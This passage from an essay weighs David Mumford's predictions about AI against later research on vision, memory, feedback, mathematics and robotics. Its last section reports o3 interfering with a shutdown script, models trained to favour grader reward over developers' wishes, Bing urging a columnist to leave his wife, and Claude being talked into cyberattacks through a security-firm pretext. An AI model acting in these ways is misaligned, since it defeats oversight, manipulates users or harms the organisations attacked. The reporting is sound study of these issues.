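Experiments show how much a model can learn about the world from text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave place names to Llama 2, a family of models trained on text, and fitted a linear probe to the models' internal activity. The probe could estimate the latitude and longitude of places that were not used to fit it. As with parse trees, this shows that the information is present but is weaker evidence that the model uses it. Even so, the information amounts to a rough map of the world, which is more than one would expect the octopus to have.

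A study of single words gives Mumford more support. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. The models' ratings were closest to people's on qualities such as how pleasant a word is. They were further off on the senses, and furthest on movement, such as how much a concept involves the hands or feet. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on visual qualities. So the lack of a body does leave a gap where Mumford would expect one, in how closely the models match people on concepts such as flowers or kicking, but that gap doesn't explain why models invent citations.

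### Vision

Mumford's first remedy for the missing body is sight. In 2020 he gave a good reason for transformers' slow start in computer vision. Attention may have to compare every pixel with every other, and even a small picture has many pixels.

Mumford submitted the commentary on October 18, 2020. Four days later, a team at Google posted *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, the paper that introduced the Vision Transformer. To reduce the number of comparisons, the model cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a word. A 224-by-224 picture has 50,176 pixels, and comparing each pixel with all of them takes about 2.5 billion scores per attention head. The same picture has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which take 38,416 scores.

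He had also suggested that transformers would do better at vision if they learned from films or from robots that move around, since motion separates an object from its background. Babies and dogs learn that way. Mumford was right that more data would make the task easier, but the Vision Transformer did well without motion, after training on some 300 million labelled still photographs.

In the 2024 text he says that he came across the Vision Transformer after his Beijing talk, when it was almost three years old. The model processes the whole grid of image patches at once, but he describes it as using a version of saccades, the jumps the eye makes from point to point. He also missed that OpenAI had let ChatGPT users submit photographs since September 2023, so his claim that GPT had no senses was already out of date when he posted it.

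Sight has not made the models reliable, however. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as identifying colours. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repetition and on close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with errors about text. The researchers built the test from questions that some model had already failed, so the 73% doesn't describe everyday use. Mumford expected the senses to correct the text, but these results suggest that the models now handle images less reliably than language.

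### Internet access, simulation and rewards

Mumford's simplest proposal was constant access to the internet, which he thought should give a model "a sense of discernment" between truth and fiction. This doesn't fit very well with his diagnosis that models hallucinate because they lack a body. A search mostly returns more text, so if it stops hallucination, the lack of a body was not the cause.

ChatGPT could already search the web when Mumford posted the proposal. Search helps because the model can take a fact from a page instead of relying on its weights, but it still has to choose a good page and report it correctly. *HalluHard* (2026) tested models' use of sources in long conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, requiring them to cite sources and checking whether those sources supported their claims. The best combination tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still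 had a hallucination rate of about 30%. The questions were deliberately hard and stronger models have appeared since, but web search did not make the models tested reliable at choosing and reporting sources.

He also recommended virtual worlds, because a robot can't collect nearly as much experience in a real room as a language model gets from text. Researchers had already shown that this could work. For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained the controller of a mechanical hand entirely in simulation. The simulator kept changing the size of the cube, the friction and other conditions, so that the real world would be one more variation. The physical hand could then turn the faces of a real cube, though it often dropped the cube on the hardest scrambles.

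The last of these proposals was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and gets a reward for success. ChatGPT's training included it from the start, with rewards based on human ratings. Its effect on hallucination depends on what earns the reward. OpenAI used much more reinforcement learning for its model o3 than for o1, largely on problems with checkable answers, and o3 reasoned better. But when OpenAI asked both models questions about people, o3 hallucinated on 33% of them and o1 on 16%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more incorrect ones.

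### Driving and robots

In 2020 Mumford wrote that driving "should be learnable by transformers", and in the book he compares it to the hand-eye coordination that babies learn in the cradle. Work at Waymo, the robotaxi company, largely supports his prediction. In *MotionLM* (2023), Waymo researchers used a transformer to predict the paths of nearby cars and pedestrians, generating movements one after another as a language model generates words. The cars also depend on laser scanners and radar, so this is not a test of transformers alone.

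Fortune reported in November 2026 that, by Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That same month, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides across the country but kept operating on city streets. The cars are safer than people on average but can still misread a scene most drivers would understand at once.

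Mumford pointed to two Google programs for robots with hands, PaLM-E and RT-2, which add vision and some movement to a language model. RT-2, from July 2023, outputs a robot's movements as if they were words. In tasks unlike those in its robot training data, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor. Part of the improvement came from text and pictures on the web, so knowledge from a program without a body made a robot more capable.

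Mumford thought robots with fluid movements and a varied grasp looked likely "in a few years", and this was a good forecast. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed its model π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training came from mobile robots doing housework. The rest came from sources such as other robots and the web, and using them eased the shortage of data that had worried him.

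His forecast that robots would have all the usual human abilities "fairly soon" was bolder. He imagined one that roams the halls of a laboratory, asks the researchers what they are working on, and builds a picture of each person's job, personality and history. Language models can already manage much of the conversation. Robots' physical abilities were further behind in October 2025, when 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. The company planned to have an employee steer NEO by remote control for chores it had not yet learned.

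## Memory, reasoning, mathematics and goals

Besides senses and a body, Mumford concluded that neural networks would need something like memory in their higher levels, feedback from there to the lower levels, and a more modular design. He gave this list at the end of the 2020 commentary, and the book repeats it unchanged. He based it on how children learn and how the cortex is wired, and hardly at all on tests of the programs.

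### Memory and learning from one example

In Mumford's account, a baby starts with a confusion of sights and sounds, notices a few simple patterns in it, and then finds patterns among those patterns. The result is a tree of concepts much like a parse tree. Some steps are sudden. A child who grasps that most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed" will apply the rule to new verbs. A child may also learn a word after hearing it once. Mumford doesn't put this fact about children on his list, but in the 2023 note on Dehaene's lectures he called a model of such "one-shot learning" a breakthrough.

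GPT-3 could already do something similar. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, Brown and colleagues gave the model an example sentence containing an invented word. They then defined another, saying that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence using it. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing "crazy farduddles", making the word plural and keeping its meaning. But its weights hadn't changed, so unlike a child, who would remember the word, it could use the word only while the definition remained in its input.

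Mumford wanted memory mainly so that a program could recognise things that have changed. People store the faces of their family and friends, but a face never matches the stored version exactly. He argued that people have to notice the differences to understand what is happening now. He also described the hippocampus as a kind of highest layer, which holds recent memories for a while, passes some on to the cortex and forgets many others. He asked whether AI should imitate this.

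So far, developers have mostly given language models memory in the form of more text. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 words and word fragments at a time, and Google's Gemini 1.5 could take in a million by 2024. That year, OpenAI let ChatGPT save notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. These methods cover much of what Mumford wanted from memory, since a model can compare a new document with an old one and list the changes. But they have no equivalent of the transfer from hippocampus to cortex. As far as the companies have disclosed, a conversation doesn't change the weights of the model used in it.

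In *Titans* (2025), Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni at Google came closer by giving a language model a small extra network whose weights keep changing as the model reads. The more a passage departs from what this network has stored, the more its weights change, and older contents gradually fade. This is close to Mumford's idea of a memory that registers differences, but they tested it only in small research models.

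### Modules, and how to join them

Mumford had in mind modules like the areas of the visual cortex, each with its own job. Many large models now have modules of a sort. In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Jiang and colleagues described a language model in which every layer has eight sub-networks, or "experts", and a small router picks two of them for each word. The model has 47 billion weights but uses only about 13 billion at a time. The researchers found no obvious division of the experts by subject, and biology abstracts and philosophy papers went to much the same ones. The design saves computation, which is a different purpose from the one Mumford gave.

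Mumford's proposal for joining two trained networks was much closer to what engineers built. He imagined a robot with one network trained to see and another trained to move. Like an infant, the robot has to learn which muscle commands lead to which changes in what it sees. He thought this shouldn't require retraining either network from scratch. Instead, he proposed adding new attention layers on top, with queries from one network and keys from the other, and training these layers on tasks that need both networks.

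Part of this idea was already in the 2017 transformer, which Google designed for translation. Its decoder uses cross-attention, taking queries from the words it has translated so far, and keys and values from the original sentence. Mumford's addition was to use cross-attention between separately trained networks.

DeepMind did so in *Flamingo* (Alayrac and colleagues, 2022), though nothing suggests that it got the idea from him. The researchers took a language model with 70 billion weights and a network trained on images, froze the weights of both, and inserted new cross-attention layers between the layers of the language model. In these, the queries come from the text and the keys and values from the picture. If x is a word's vector and v stands for the picture, each new attention step computes

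x + tanh(a) · CrossAttention(x, v)

where a is a learned number that starts at 0. Since tanh(0) = 0, the picture has no effect at first and the language model works exactly as it did before. Training then lets the picture in gradually. With 32 examples of a task in its prompt, Flamingo beat the best specially trained systems on 6 of 16 tasks. In a smaller version, the researchers also tried letting the language model's weights change, and the overall score fell by 8%. When they trained the language model from scratch, it fell by 13%. Mumford was right that one should leave the original networks alone, at least with this design and amount of data.

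Mumford had also asked how two networks would "know" that they had found the same concept. Merullo and colleagues tested this in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022). They froze an image network and a language model and trained only a matrix to turn the image network's vectors into inputs for the language model. The language model could then describe pictures. Even an image network trained without words conveyed whether an animal was large or small, but it was worse at conveying whether the animal was a hippo or an elephant. Separately trained networks seem to learn some of the same "reusable parts", as Mumford, following Stuart Geman, called them, and training with the names people give to things helps them learn others in common.

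A model can also combine senses without joining networks that are already trained. Google trained its Gemini models on text, images and sound together from the start.

### Two kinds of feedback

Mumford cared about feedback more than any other item on the list, and he had been writing about it for thirty years. The cortex has pathways that run back from higher areas to lower ones. Mumford recalls that when he took up neurobiology in the 1980s, modellers said these pathways merely adjusted attention, which he thought made no sense. He proposed that the pathways help the brain apply Bayes' rule.

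In the simplest version, which he calls naive, the higher area sends down the probabilities of various interpretations, and the lower area multiplies them by how well each fits the signal. Suppose you are reading about pets and come to a smudged word that could be "cat" or "cot". The context makes "cat" 90% likely and "cot" 10%. A smudge like this one would appear with probability 0.3 if the letter were an "a" and 0.6 if it were an "o". Then

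0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33

and the share of "cat" in the total is 0.27/0.33, or 82%. You read "cat", although the smudge looks more like an "o".

For artificial networks, Mumford suggested a new kind of transformer that would take its queries and values from the lower network and its keys from the layers added above it. Taken literally, this would do less than he wanted, because an attention head passes on values, and these would all come from the lower network. The higher layers could only change how much each value counts, which closely resembles the adjustment of attention that he had rejected as an explanation of the brain.

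He also saw that the scheme makes the computation circular, because the lower layers would need results from the higher ones, which in turn depend on them. Eight months earlier, Fan and colleagues at Facebook had published a way to avoid this in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020). Their design avoids the circularity by letting every layer use the results of all layers, including the top one, but only for earlier words. This makes training slower, because the model has to finish each word before it starts the next, while an ordinary transformer processes all the words of a training text at once. As far as the companies have published, the leading models mostly don't have top-down connections of this kind.

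Language models do have feedback in a looser sense, because they read what they have written. This is the outer loop that The Transmitter compared to one in the brain, and it can do much more than help a model continue a sentence. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues gave a successor of GPT-3 simple arithmetic problems in words, and it solved 17.7% of them. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, without changing the network, the model wrote out its working first and solved 78.7%.

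The number of layers explains part of this. Each layer performs one round of attention, so a model with 96 layers has 96 rounds to produce its next word, however hard the question is. If it writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input, and the model has another 96 rounds to work with it. Merrill and Sabharwal proved more generally, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), that intermediate steps let a transformer solve problems that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, it can't solve when it has to answer at once.

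Developers then began to train models to use the loop well. OpenAI released the first widely known "reasoning model", o1, in September 2024. A few months later, DeepSeek described how it had trained one such model, R1-Zero, by rewarding it mainly for correct final answers. Its score on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its reasoning also grew longer, and it began to go back and check earlier steps, although nobody had given it examples of this. Later systems also reread notes, search results and the output of programs they have run. An agent that runs its code and reads the error message compares what it expected with what happened, which is the role Mumford gave to feedback in the brain.

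The evidence therefore supports the need for feedback through text, but not Mumford's claim that general AI needs connections from higher layers to lower ones. The two kinds of feedback are quite different in practice. In GPT-3, the vector at the top of the network has 12,288 numbers, but only one word or fragment returns to the bottom at a time, and a choice among the 50,257 possible ones carries at most 16 bits. The loop through text also doesn't revise how the model first processed an earlier word. It only adds new words that may correct the old ones.

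Direct connections may still prove better. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao and colleagues fed the top layer's vector straight back in as the next input instead of turning it into words. On some logic puzzles that require searching through many possibilities, their small model did better than one that reasoned in words, but it did worse on school arithmetic.

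### Mathematics without senses

Although Mumford is a Fields medallist, his essays on AI don't discuss whether a language model could do mathematics, and neither do the book's chapters on consciousness, the foundations of mathematics and the future. The points about machines below extend his views, and he may not agree with them.

Mumford's view of mathematics would fit well with his argument about the missing body. In chapter 13, he writes that to an applied mathematician, the essence of the subject is finding the parts of the world that numbers can describe and the rules those numbers obey. He trusts that the axioms of arithmetic are free of contradiction because they model things like accounting, which works. Higher set theory reminds him of medieval theologians applying relentless logic to mystical questions.

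Mumford even thinks that experience of the world can help settle what the axioms should be. His example is Christopher Freiling's argument against the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel and Cohen had shown that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute it. If the hypothesis and the axiom of choice are both true, the points of a line segment can be put in an order in which each point has only countably many before it (no more than there are whole numbers). Freiling imagines throwing two darts at the segment. Wherever the first dart lands, the second will miss the points that come before it, because a random dart has no chance of hitting a countable set. But either dart could count as the first, so neither point comes before the other, which is impossible in an ordering. Treating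 either dart as the first isn't valid in standard probability theory, but Mumford accepts it because he thinks randomness is as real as anything in mathematics.

On this view, a machine that had never seen anything thrown might prove theorems well enough but still have a poor sense of which axioms to believe. That would be a much smaller handicap than the one Mumford saw in GPT. He objected that a system with only text can't compare a sentence with the thing it is about. A formal proof, however, can be checked using only symbols. Someone writes the statement and the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. A model can learn from millions of these checks. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, since the program will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

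Judging by the results of 2026, lacking a body has done little to hold the models back in mathematics. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. Counterexamples, which take more patience than insight to find, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

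Mumford had written about the Riemann hypothesis himself, in a chapter that shows what one can discover by looking at numbers. The zeros correspond to waves in the density of the primes when the primes are plotted on a logarithmic scale. "Thinking like an engineer", Mumford asked whether the lowest zero was visible in the smallest primes. He replaced close pairs by the number between them (12 for 11 and 13), left out isolated primes such as 23, and got the sequence 2, 3, 5, 7, 12, 18, 30, 42. Each term is about 1.557 times the one before. A wave with that spacing has frequency 2π/log(1.557), or about 14.2, and the lowest zero is at 14.13. His observation depends on numerical data, but a program can list primes and fit a curve to them without having seen anything.

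Software has the same advantage as formal proof, because a computer can run the code and test it. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. In November 2026 it reported that the length of task models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. That length had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR also saw progress on tasks that are hard to score, so the improvement isn't limited to work a machine can check.

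### Goals, emotions and misuse

Goals matter more as models take on longer tasks. In *Consciousness, Robots, and DNA*, Mumford accepts that a robot will need objectives, such as helping people, and says that this "scares the pants off of pessimists". He doesn't share this fear, and asks, "Why should a machine be concerned with self-preservation unless told to do so?" Evolution gave animals a drive to survive and to control their surroundings, but he sees no need to program this into a machine, and suggests teaching it the doctor's oath to do no harm. His 2024 letter gives the basis for this confidence by tracing human drives to our genes, which machines don't have.

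The usual answer is that a machine has a reason to survive even without a built-in drive to do so, because survival is useful for almost any other goal. Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Suppose a machine can let its owner switch it off, or stay on and bring about any one of nine other outcomes, and its goal ranks these ten outcomes at random. Being switched off will rank first one time in ten, so the other nine times the machine has a reason to stay on. Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

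These results apply to perfect planners whose goals are chosen at random. Developers don't choose goals that way, and a model whose only goal is to answer the current question has little reason to keep running afterwards. Still, experiments have produced behaviour that fits Omohundro's argument. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7. It probably did this to finish the problems rather than from any fear of death, which gives one answer to Mumford's question of why a machine would resist without being told to.

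Another difficulty with "unless told to do so" is that engineers write very little of a language model's behaviour into its code. Most of it comes from text by people who did want to survive, and from later training that rewards some outputs over others. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied the effects of such training in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They took versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and then observed which it chose. Later versions more often chose what the grader would reward. The training produced this tendency even though nobody had asked for it. The experiment doesn't show a wish to survive, but it is strong evidence against the assumption that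 a machine will have only the aims its makers give it.

Mumford had been more careful in the book, written a year before the talk. He wrote that robots might express the drives their programmers gave them "in unexpected ways", and he called this the alignment problem. He also retold Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me*, whose robot, Adam, would be a good argument against relying on an oath. Adam is thrifty and honest but doesn't understand loyalty, and its actions send one of its owners to jail.

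Mumford wrote that he might be wrong, but he saw no reason to expect an AI to "exhibit any emotions at all" unless someone programmed them in. Five months before the talk, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a GPT model, had told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft had not programmed it to say this. A program that learns from human writing also learns to write emotionally, so it can exhibit emotions whether or not it feels them.

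Mumford had expected it to be much harder for machines to learn to recognise and imitate feelings. In chapter 10, he proposed collecting data from volunteers who would listen to novels in a brain scanner while researchers recorded their hormones and heartbeat. An algorithm could then look for clusters in which a state of the brain and body goes with a kind of social situation. He thought robots would need such an analysis to respond properly to people, and that an AI could be conscious only if it had emotions of its own. Chatbots instead learned to recognise and imitate feelings from text alone. This gives them some of what he called "artificial empathy", but it doesn't bear on his claim about consciousness.

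Mumford worried mainly about how people would use AI. He wrote that criminals had turned every creation of Silicon Valley against naive users, and he assumed that criminals or criminal regimes would build an urge to control humans into their robots. He was right about the misuse, though it has often taken less effort than he imagined. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The model did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers got it to do this by telling it that it worked for a security firm and was testing the targets' defences, without putting any urge into its code.
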